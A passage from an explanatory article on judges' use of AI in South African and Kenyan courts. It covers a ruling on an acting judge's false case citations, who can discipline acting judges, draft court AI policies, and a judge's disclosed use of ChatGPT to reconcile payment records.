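The father was wealthy and had lawyers who checked the judgment closely. In a small Kenyan claim, the loser might never look up the cases the judge cited, and a false one could remain on the public record.

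It was also unclear who could discipline the acting judge. Opperman wrote that South Africa's Judicial Service Commission had no authority over acting judges because it does not appoint them. She sent her ruling to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers and can investigate the acting judge as a lawyer. The usual response to misconduct by an acting judge is to let the appointment expire, but this leaves no public finding and does not protect the lawyer's future clients.

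Opperman found no reported case, in South Africa or most other countries, in which a court concluded that a judge had used AI in a ruling. However, *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the cases in the public tracker include judges' own orders. Judges and their staff use the same kinds of software as lawyers, so they can make the same mistakes.

South Africa, like Kenya, was still working on an AI policy for its courts. Its judges discussed the draft at their conference in July 2026 and asked a steering committee to finish it and include clear rules on permitted and prohibited uses. Mawson reports that in early October a High Court judge told the Judicial Service Commission that the policy was still being finalised after colleagues had raised concerns about governance and data security.

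In the meantime, South African judges have had to decide for themselves how to use AI. In August, the judge in *Absa Bank v Masina* asked ChatGPT to reconcile a borrower's payment records with the bank's ledger. She disclosed this in her judgment and said she had examined the reconciliation and was satisfied that it was accurate. A losing party who reads such a disclosure knows which calculation to check and can challenge it on appeal.

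Kenya's draft policy would bar a judge from putting such records into ChatGPT, but it gives parties no clear right to know that a court has used AI. India's draft would require courts to tell parties when AI materially helps with case management, document analysis or administration that may affect their proceedings.
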